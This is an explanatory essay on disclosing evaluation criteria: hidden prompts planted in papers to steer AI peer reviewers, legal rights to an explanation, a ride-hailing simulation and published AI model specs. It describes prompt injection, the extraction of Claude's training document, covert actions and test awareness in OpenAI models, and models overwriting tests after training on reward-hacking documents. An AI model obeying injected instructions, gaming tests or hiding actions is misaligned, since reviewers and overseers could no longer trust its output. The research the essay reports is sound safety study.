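NeurIPS, another large AI conference, was more secretive about its own hidden instructions in 2026. Its organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the details would make the method less effective (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*). One reviewer found the same instruction in all four papers she had to review, which suggests that a person who spotted it once could recognise it elsewhere. Because the instructions were secret, another reviewer wrongly thought a paper's authors had inserted one and initially rejected the paper.

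Published criteria probably didn't cause authors to hide messages in their papers, since an author can ask for a positive review without knowing how reviewers judge papers. The three longer messages did mention criteria such as novelty and rigour, but researchers already know that reviewers look for these.

Official disclosure that an AI was reading doesn't explain the hidden messages either, since many journals and conferences had said that no AI would be. Authors acted on suspicion. One author interviewed for the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) hid messages in response to reviews that seemed to come from a language model. Reviewers' secret use of AI left authors with a grievance and no proper way to complain. But 18 papers can't show how many authors would have behaved differently under an open policy. Announcing an AI reviewer might even attract more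 hidden messages, because authors would know that a model would read them.

The evaluator therefore has to protect the model whether or not it discloses the criteria. Lin suggests comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text visible in an image of the page, since hidden words appear only in the first. This wouldn't detect instructions in plain sight, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers who know about a defence can often get around it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence limited the potential damage at its 2026 conference by omitting scores from its AI reviews and leaving the final decision to humans. Every submitted paper received one of these reviews, openly labelled as AI.

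### Which rubrics survive publication

Once people can use a language model to meet a rubric, its usefulness depends on whether the evaluator wants good writing or wants to learn about the writer. A company that buys picture captions can publish "accurate and specific" and accept help from any tool, because it wants better captions. An employer who uses a letter to judge how well an applicant reasons can't rely on the letter in the same way. Even the rewritten criterion for the bakery's van measures the quality of the advice, not the ability of the person who submitted it.

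| Published criterion | What an applicant can do with a language model | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 words | Pad the text | No |
| Well written and engaging | Have the model write it, perhaps in a style the judge favours | Only if the evaluator wants the text itself, and the judge's taste matches its readers' |
| Recommendation follows from the figures in the file | Get a sound answer without understanding it | Yes for judging the advice, no for judging the applicant |
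| Has managed a budget, as a former employer confirms | Describe the experience better, but not invent it safely | Yes |
| Can defend the recommendation in a live interview with new figures | Practise beforehand | Yes, if the applicant has no help during the interview |

The last two criteria work because the evaluator checks something outside the submitted text. The new figures in the interview are held-out items, so the employer can publish the criterion and keep only the figures secret.

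An evaluator can test a rubric with little effort before publishing it by asking a language model to write the worst answer that would still get full marks. The AI judge then grades the answer, and a human expert reviews it. If the judge gives it full marks but the expert finds it useless, the evaluator should rewrite the rubric, because applicants can run the same test.

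## Rights to an explanation and their limits

Some scoring rules and rubrics stop working once people know them. An evaluator that uses one may still owe the people it judges an explanation, morally or legally. Legislators in the EU and the US have mostly required evaluators to name the main factors and to explain individual decisions, without requiring them to reveal exact weights or code.

### Why an evaluator might owe an explanation

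Explanations help people correct errors, such as another person's missed payment appearing in a borrower's record. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from Europe's main federation of consumer groups, quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on their other rights. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. On this view, an explanation is a means of using other rights, so it is worth little to someone who cannot challenge the decision.

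People also need to plan. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells of a king who writes a legal code, promises to decide every case by it, and keeps it a state secret. His subjects resent being judged by rules they can't know. A borrower who needs a good score to buy a home is in a similar but milder position. She can try another bank, though this won't help much if all the banks buy their scores from the same credit bureau.

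People may have a claim to hear the reasons for a decision simply because it is about them. A woman who learns that a bank refused her credit because of her postcode can reply that her neighbours' debts aren't hers. Without an explanation, she can't challenge the reason, and the bank never has to consider whether it was a good one. However, employers reject candidates every day without saying why, and few people think this a serious wrong. The claim seems stronger against evaluators that hold power over many people, such as tax authorities and credit bureaus, than against a shop hiring one assistant.

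### If disclosure lowers accuracy

Suppose a bank judges 1,000 applicants by a secret rule and misjudges 60 of them, 20 because of mistakes in their records. When it starts to explain its refusals, 15 of those 20 get their records corrected. But other applicants use the explanations to game the rule, which causes 40 new errors. The bank now misjudges 60 − 15 + 40 = 85 applicants. Anyone who values explanations only because they reduce the number of errors should prefer the secret rule.

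However, this conflict is often avoidable. Before calculating a score, the bank can show every applicant the records it holds about them and invite corrections, which reveals little about the rule. The argument from correcting errors therefore mainly supports giving people access to their own data, and it rarely requires disclosure that makes gaming easier.

The argument from planning holds even if the secret score is right about everybody, because a borrower who can't work towards a loan has still lost something. But it only supports disclosing factors that people can change, and only if they learn about them in time. It also doesn't support disclosing information to help people cheat. A taxpayer, for example, can plan her affairs using the published tax code without knowing which returns the authority will audit.

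Of the arguments for disclosure, the claim that people are owed reasons is the least weakened if disclosure makes decisions less accurate, because it doesn't depend on better outcomes. It also requires fairly little disclosure, since a person can assess the grounds for a decision without knowing the weights or the threshold. But some accurate rules have no reasons worth giving. If a lender refuses someone because people with her pattern of phone calls tend to default, it can truthfully tell her so, but she can hardly argue with a correlation. A lender that took this claim seriously would probably have to give up some accurate proxies that it couldn't defend to applicants.

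These arguments don't justify disclosure in every case. If applicants gamed the criteria and used up a benefits budget before the money reached the poorest families, those families would have a complaint too. It seems reasonable to let evaluators withhold weights and thresholds when they can show that disclosure would do serious harm, but to require a much stronger justification for withholding a person's own data or the reasons for her result.

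### The GDPR and the ten-euro phone contract

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

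In a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed a possible loophole for credit bureaus, which only calculate scores and leave the decision to the lender. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone.

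In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much a credit bureau must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that the bureau had broken the law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. She had to go to court again to get that ruling enforced, and the second court asked the CJEU what the bureau had to tell her.

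According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the credit bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed list of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because she has to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision.

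Under the invented loan rule, the bank could tell the applicant with 88 points that it considered their payment record, the age of their oldest account and their debts, and that it would have approved them if their three-year record of punctual payments had been 11 months longer. (They would then have had 94 + 47 − 20 = 121 points.) This explanation would probably satisfy the court, although it includes neither the weights nor the threshold. Disclosing the formula would also help the applicant because the rule is so simple, but most people would learn nothing from a formula with 300 features.

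The ruling therefore reduces the conflict between explanation and secrecy without removing it. A bank can comply without publishing its rule, but if it gives every refused applicant a counterfactual, people can pool the counterfactuals to work out the rule.

The court also ruled that an evaluator who objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country can't set a rule in advance that trade secrets normally override the right of access, as an Austrian law had done.

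This puts an independent body between the evaluator and the applicant. The press release mentions trade secrets and third parties' data but not gaming, so a bank that feared applicants would game its rule would probably have to present the rule as a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret partly as information that has commercial value because it is secret, which seems to fit a rule that stops working when people know it. The argument may therefore be easy to make, but the bank would have to persuade an official who had seen the rule.

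These rights may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. They would also let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A lender might use the second change to refuse requests from people who collect explanations to reconstruct its rule, and perhaps also from people who only want to learn how to qualify. Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026, and usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

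### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right to an explanation is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions that a computer makes alone. If a bank employee genuinely considers a program's recommendation before refusing a loan, the applicant may have no right to an explanation of the program's logic.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, so it can still apply when a human makes the final decision. Under the current text, available in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right is limited to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include scoring borrowers, selecting job applicants and marking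 students' work, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these restrictions may limit its practical impact.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that most of the Act took effect in August 2026 as planned, although legislators had just postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) doesn't mention Article 86, so a refused applicant could argue that the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026.

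But the regulation does postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk. For the listed uses, that section applies only from 2 December 2027, so a lender could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. Article 111(2), also amended, supports the lender. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before that date, which includes every system in use today, unless the systems' designs change significantly from then on. So people probably can't rely on Article 86 until December 2027, and some older systems may be exempt for longer, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

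Legislators also postponed a more basic duty until December 2027. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system scored them is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

### Telling workers the rules in advance

The GDPR and the AI Act mostly help people after a decision. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, does more to help them plan ahead. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

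Article 9 requires a platform to disclose the main parameters of its automated decisions, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. The platform must do this in writing and in plain language, by the first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions. Job applicants must get the information before the selection process starts. Workers' representatives receive a more detailed version, and public authorities can ask for one. If these rules had covered the freelancers Rahman interviewed, the platform would have had to tell them what raised and lowered their ratings.

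Under Article 11, workers can also ask for an explanation of any automated decision and speak to a human contact about it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under Article 21, courts hearing a legal dispute can order a platform to reveal confidential evidence and can take measures to protect it.

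Businesses that sell through platforms have had a similar right since 2020. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a hotel booking site, for example, to tell hotels which main parameters determine their ranking and why some count more than others. Search engines must publish this information. The regulation is still in force, but the Commission has proposed repealing it in the same draft that would amend the GDPR.

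### Credit refusals and teachers' scores in the United States

US law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

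The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It requires lenders to give the true reasons even when the link to creditworthiness isn't obvious, as with the age of the applicant's car. But a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The applicant with 88 points might receive a letter that gives only "length of credit history" as the reason, and not learn that 11 more months would have been enough.

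In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025 alone. But such circulars only interpret the law. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders have it even if the bureau withdraws its guidance.

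Public bodies in the US can also owe an explanation under the Constitution, as a school district in Houston found. The district scored teachers with a statistical system that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it aimed to remove most of those with low scores. The software company SAS ran the system and kept its code secret, even from the district. Teachers couldn't check their own scores, and the district admitted that it didn't check them either. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

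In 2017 a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes someone's property, which can include a secure job. The judge noted that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district settled later that year and agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

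The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public body can't give people a fair hearing without exposing a company's trade secrets, the remedy is to stop using the secret system for such decisions. The public body then has to find a system it can explain. This solution is attractive, but the ruling has limited force because it came from a trial-level court before any trial, and private employers don't owe their staff constitutional due process.

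The table places these duties on the ladder of disclosure.

| Duty | Level of disclosure | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11), from December 2027 | That the system exists | The person it judges |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Factors and individual reasons, perhaps with a counterfactual | The person who asks; an authority or court sees disputed secrets |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and individual reasons | The person who asks |
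| Platform Work Directive, Articles 9 and 11 | Factors, their relative importance and individual reasons | Workers and applicants; representatives and authorities get more detail |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Factors and why some count for more | Businesses on the platform; for search engines, the public |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Individual reasons | The refused applicant |
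| Houston ruling | Enough to check the calculation, which may include the code | The teacher whose job is at risk |

None of the laws in the table requires an evaluator to publish its exact weights or threshold. A rule requiring disclosure of "relative importance" comes closest, but a lender could satisfy it by saying payment history counts most and debt least.

### Where the law makes room for gaming

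Some laws exempt evaluators from disclosures that would help people cheat. Under Article 5(6) of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, platforms and search engines don't have to disclose their algorithms. They can also withhold any information that "with reasonable certainty" would enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results. This test is demanding enough that a booking site can't keep a parameter secret merely because hotels might respond to it. A hotel might respond by improving its rooms, which wouldn't deceive or harm consumers.

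The US Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, sets a lower bar for secrecy. It exempts law-enforcement guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a federal appeals court stressed that the agency needs to show only a chance of a reasonably expected risk, and doesn't have to prove that anyone would evade the law. A separate provision of the tax code lets the government withhold its standards for choosing returns to audit if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. If publishing a formula had a one-in-five chance of leading to cheating, a tax authority could probably keep it secret under the American exemption, but a search engine couldn't rely on the European one.

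It makes sense for the tests to differ. An audit formula only determines whom the authority checks, and people can still contest the tax bill that follows. A ranking can determine whether a hotel gets any guests. The low bar for enforcement is harder to defend when the score itself leads to suspicion or loss of benefits.

In 2020, the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch government had used to combine data from many agencies and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government refused to reveal the risk model, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour to it. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. The judges didn't deny that people might game the model, but they required enough openness for someone to check it. The government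 could perhaps have achieved this by showing the model to an independent body.

The GDPR has no general exception for withholding explanations that could help people game an evaluation. Article 23 lets countries restrict people's rights by law for purposes such as taxation and preventing crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Private lenders and employers usually have to rely on trade secrecy instead, which means arguing about their commercial interests when their real concern is the accuracy of their evaluations.

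### A simulation of compulsory disclosure

The Platform Work Directive is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates what might happen when a ride-hailing platform must tell its drivers the rules and the drivers use AI to decide what to do.

The platform in the simulation sends "rebalancing offers", which pay idle drivers to move to areas that need more cars. The payment always covers the cost of the drive but is less than the driver would earn from a passenger over the same distance. A driver who accepts can't pick anyone up on the way. Wang and Fielbaum compared two ways of deciding where to send drivers. Under a *reactive* policy, the platform counts the ride requests it has just lost in each area and sends drivers to cover them with as little travel as possible. Under an *anticipatory* policy, it forecasts demand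 and moves drivers only when it expects the extra commission to exceed the payments.

In the larger of two experiments, a language model made the decisions for 500 drivers in Manhattan, with instructions to maximise each driver's net income. In one condition the drivers saw only market information. In the other they also read six paragraphs describing the rules in plain language, at the level of detail in Article 9 and without formulas or numbers.

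| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offers refused, rules hidden | About 80% | About 80% |
| Offers refused, rules disclosed | About 25% | About 25% |
| Effect of disclosure on the platform's profit | −3.7% | None |

Disclosure made the drivers far more cooperative, even though each was pursuing only its own income. Similarly, students in the rubric studies did better work once they knew what their teachers wanted. But more cooperation doesn't help a platform whose instructions are poor. The platform pays for every accepted move, and the reactive policy doesn't check whether a move will earn more than it costs. That may be why disclosure reduced profit under this policy only.

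The policy also determined whether informed drivers gained at other drivers' expense. Wang and Fielbaum ran versions in which some drivers used AI and the rest obeyed the platform. The AI-assisted drivers mostly took fares from the obedient ones under the reactive policy, but under the anticipatory policy they served extra passengers whom the platform would otherwise have lost. A platform that has to disclose a rule like the reactive one might therefore do better to change the rule than to explain it vaguely.

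These results come from language models, and real drivers may behave differently. Wang and Fielbaum used the models as stand-ins for an assistant that a driver might use, and did not check them against human drivers who had read such rules. The models had no memory beyond each prompt, so they couldn't build up strategies over weeks as people do. The researchers also wrote the rules clearly and in good faith, whereas a real platform might prefer to disclose as little as the law allows.

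The simulation also left out an important kind of gaming, because its drivers could refuse requests but couldn't go offline. Real drivers have logged off together to create a shortage and push up fares, and a clear description of how the platform sets prices could make that easier.

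## Publishing how AI models are meant to behave

Wang and Fielbaum needed six paragraphs to tell simulated drivers how a platform made one kind of offer. A general-purpose chatbot must handle almost any request, so its developer needs a much longer document to set out how it should behave. This is called a *model spec*, short for model specification. OpenAI publishes one under that name, Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct.

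A model spec has two roles. Inside the company, the developer uses it as a rubric to train and grade the model. For the public, it describes how the model will treat people's requests. In this second role, the user is the one being evaluated, because the model judges whether and how to help. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, and that it should avoid abuse by default but generally agree to insult a user who asks for a "roast".

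A company can train a model on a spec without publishing it, as Anthropic did with the forerunner of its constitution.

### Three documents compared

OpenAI released its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its "root" rules, which mostly forbid serious harm. The next level contains rules that OpenAI can vary between products, followed by instructions from developers who build on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines on matters such as tone rank last, and the model can drop them when the context suggests it.

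*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise explains what Anthropic wants and why, and asks the model to use its judgment. It acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but favours judgment because rules can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw. A reader therefore learns a good deal about Anthropic's aims but can't always predict how Claude will answer a particular request.

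The companies also wrote for different readers. OpenAI's spec is mainly for people, whereas Anthropic's is mainly for Claude.

Microsoft's draft is at an earlier stage. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to keep people in control of very advanced AI. In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, September 2026) reported that Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training and that a revised version would guide its models from 2027. Outsiders can therefore object to the rules before Microsoft trains models on them, but can't yet test whether a model follows them.

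| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | The Model Spec and a set of compliance tests | The full constitution | A draft code |
| What may stay unpublished | Some detailed policies and the training methods | Some specific guidelines, used mainly in training | Unclear until a model follows the code |
| Reasons given | People can understand, question and help improve the model's behaviour | People can tell intended behaviour from unintended, make informed choices and give feedback | The code is meant to keep people in control of AI |

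OpenAI leaves out training details because they may change even when the intended behaviour doesn't, and because it wants the document to be readable. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI said that the public text might not include every detail but was fully consistent with the behaviour the company intended. Askell and colleagues make a similar promise about Anthropic's unpublished guidelines: it should be possible to explain each one using the published principles. They expect these guidelines to be mostly mundane.

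### The case for publication

The case for publishing a spec has four premises.

1. Without the text, outsiders often can't tell an intended behaviour from a fault.
2. With it, they can criticise the rules and get some of them changed.
3. They can also check whether the model follows the rules.
4. The published text is the one the developer really uses.

Publishing how a model is meant to behave helps users tell faults from intended behavior. Suppose a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model responds with questions about the ethics of selling tobacco. Some companies might want that response, but OpenAI's spec gives almost exactly this one as an example of a violation, so the user can report it as a fault instead of wondering whether the company intended it.

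A spec doesn't explain everything a user sees, because a product includes more than a model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asked Claude 4 Opus for a study plan in synthetic biology and got a refusal. The paper attributes the refusal to a separate filter that checks for biological risks. Someone with only the constitution could see that refusing a harmless request was a mistake, but not whether the model or the filter had made it.

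Some evidence supports the second premise. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes in its spec, and outside academics have begun to examine Anthropic's. For instance, Mor, Abend and colleagues analyse the 84-page document in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. But each company still decides which criticisms to accept.

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. OpenAI's spec includes promises about the company's own intentions, such as not optimising answers for revenue. Users can see the model's answers but not what the company was optimising for. A critic on the LessWrong page *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* objects that publishing a full spec means little unless the company commits to keep doing so, since it could later switch to a secret one without breaking any promise. The critic also wants companies to disclose the specs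 of models they use only internally, where a more powerful model might help with research or lobbying. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

An auditor could address part of this problem by comparing the published text with the instructions and grading criteria the company uses in training. Testing the model from outside can show whether it behaves as the published text describes, but it can't replace the auditor's comparison.

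### Testing models against their spec

Zhang and colleagues ran a large test of this kind. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation". Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them.

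The researchers could measure this divergence without a spec, but they needed one to judge which answers broke the rules. OpenAI's was the only detailed spec available at the time, so they could check only the five OpenAI models for compliance. Three of the five authors were affiliated with Anthropic, which shows that publishing a spec lets even a competitor's staff check compliance.

Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the spec and judged the answers. An answer failed if at least two of the three found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests drawn from the whole collection and 1,000 on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly.

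| | All requests | Requests with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five models passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers designed every request to be difficult, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use. The last row is the most informative about the spec itself, because if five models try different approaches and all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least.

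Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with dangerous acts. If a request could be legitimate research or preparation for harm, refusing may break the first rule and helping may break the second. Other conflicts are more debatable. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this violates OpenAI's rule about presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, and they compare the refusal with the tobacco example. But the essay would have to mislead readers, whereas a business plan for a tobacco company needn't contain anything false.

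The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of answers and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%. They agreed 67.5% of the time, which is far from reliable but better than the roughly 51% expected if they had picked answers at random at those rates. In one case, a user asked for a full breakdown of a bank's algorithm for approving loans, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude found this acceptable, while o3 called it financial advice without the required disclaimer. The voting rule also greatly affects the results. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4% of the most divisive requests, instead of 9.7%.

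Some failures have causes other than the spec. OpenAI usually writes its spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, so a model may break a rule that it hasn't yet learned. Training can also accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour.

Passing doesn't prove that an answer is good either. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models passed by refusing to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. A developer that trained only for compliance would have no reason to prefer the more helpful answer.

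In March 2026 OpenAI released its own compliance tests, which use a small number of examples to cover as many of the spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports that newer models do better, though this is partly because it tested older models against newer rules. Other researchers can repeat these tests, but any developer could also train a model on the published examples. Researchers can avoid that problem by writing new cases from the public text, as Zhang and colleagues did.

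### Can users exploit the rules?

The main argument against publishing a spec is that people will word harmful requests to fit it. This argument assumes that the rules depend on things users can fake, that users couldn't easily discover the rules by trial and error, and that the extra harm would outweigh the benefit to honest users.

The first assumption holds for some rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more willing to give details about dangerous doses of medication if the business using it says that it works with intensive-care teams. Someone who reads this could set up an application with a false description. Claude usually can't check the description, so it is weak evidence of a legitimate purpose. However, people could guess without reading the rule that claiming to be a doctor or nurse might help, and real medical services also learn from the rule what information to provide.

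Other rules are meant to apply whatever explanation the user gives. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse serious help with biological weapons even when the person asking is probably a vaccine researcher. Since no cover story is supposed to work, publishing the rule doesn't show users which one to tell. Claude will sometimes refuse real vaccine researchers as a result. Askell and colleagues note that firm rules generally make a model harder to manipulate, which makes them safer to publish than rules that depend on the user's explanation.

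OpenAI also anticipates users who quote its Model Spec back at the model. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI tells the model not to let users' arguments, including arguments about how to read the spec, change how it interprets higher-level rules. A model won't always follow that instruction. Determined attackers have broken many defences that looked strong, but they can do so without access to the spec.

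The second assumption is weak for chatbots, because a user sees the answer within seconds and can reword the request. Someone looking for weak points could also compare the answers of several models, as Zhang and colleagues did before consulting any spec. Publication still saves attackers some effort and may reveal a gap they would have missed. But it probably helps auditors more, since they can't identify a violation without the rules.

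Nobody seems to have tested the third assumption directly. Researchers could do so by asking two groups of testers to get forbidden answers from the same model and giving only one group the spec. If the groups succeeded equally often, the developer would have little reason to keep the spec secret.

### The document that Claude revealed

A company may not be able to keep an unpublished spec secret, because the model itself can reveal the text. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, explains that this text wasn't in the model's system prompt, the instructions a company places before a conversation. The model had apparently memorised it during training. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used such a document, and in January 2026 Anthropic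 published the full constitution.

Kerckhoffs worried that an enemy would capture a codebook from a soldier. A company that trains a public model on a secret text may be giving every user a partial copy. It can't easily undo this, because removing the text from the model may require more training.

This is only one case, and successfully kept secrets don't appear in the record. Weiss also couldn't be certain that the text was real until Anthropic confirmed it, because language models can invent convincing documents. If Anthropic had said nothing, people would have been unsure which passages to trust. The method also works only on text that the model has learned, so it wouldn't reveal a separate filter's threshold or test questions that the developer kept out of training.

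The case therefore supports the claim that a spec is hard to keep secret once a developer has trained a widely available model on it. It is weaker evidence on whether the leak did harm. Anthropic's decision to publish the constitution suggests that the company saw little danger in readers knowing its principles, though it may have planned to publish them anyway.

### Teaching a model its spec

A developer can also train a model without showing it any written standard. Usually, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. The model has to learn the criteria from the rewards, much as the freelancers in Rahman's study tried to work out what raised their ratings. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the model may learn to write those.

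Giving the raters a spec makes their choices more consistent, but the model being trained may still receive only the rewards. When OpenAI published its first spec in 2024, it said it would explore how far models could learn from the text directly, as *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes. Later that year Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described OpenAI's method for doing so in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It works roughly like this:

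1. A model receives a request together with the relevant rules. It reasons about how they apply and writes an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
3. The developer trains the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, but leaves out the rules. The model has to learn them in order to reproduce the reasoning.
4. Further training rewards answers that a judge with access to the rules rates highly.

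In the tobacco example, a model trained only on rewards might learn that raters like business plans. A model trained in this way would also practise reasoning that the business is legal and that it should assume good intentions and not lecture the user. It might then apply the same reasoning to a request about opening a casino.

Anthropic uses its constitution in similarly varied ways. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself writes training material based on the text, including documents that help it understand the constitution, sample conversations, and rankings of possible answers.

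Askell and colleagues want Claude to learn reasons as well as rules. If they taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping, and this could affect its behaviour in unrelated conversations. They present this as their current understanding of training, and the constitution doesn't include an experiment that tests the example.

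A model that knows the standard could also learn to look compliant. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught OpenAI models a short spec that prohibited covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common, so the improvement may be smaller outside tests.

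This is a reason to doubt compliance tests, but only a weak reason not to publish the spec, because the model learns the spec in training whether or not the public can read it. Training on rewards alone doesn't remove the problem either, since a model can learn what pleases its graders without a written list.

### When later models read the text

Publication can still affect models in another way, because developers train new models on web text that includes descriptions of how AI systems behave. Two sets of experiments suggest that such descriptions can influence the models trained on them.

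Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, had a language model write two collections of documents about Claude. One described Claude as prone to *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and the other said Claude never does this. Neither collection contained demonstrations of the behaviour for a model to copy. Models trained on the first collection became more likely to flatter users and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Those trained on the second showed no change or improved. Ordinary later training removed the most serious misbehaviour, but some milder effects could persist.

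In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse on the researchers' tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects without eliminating them.

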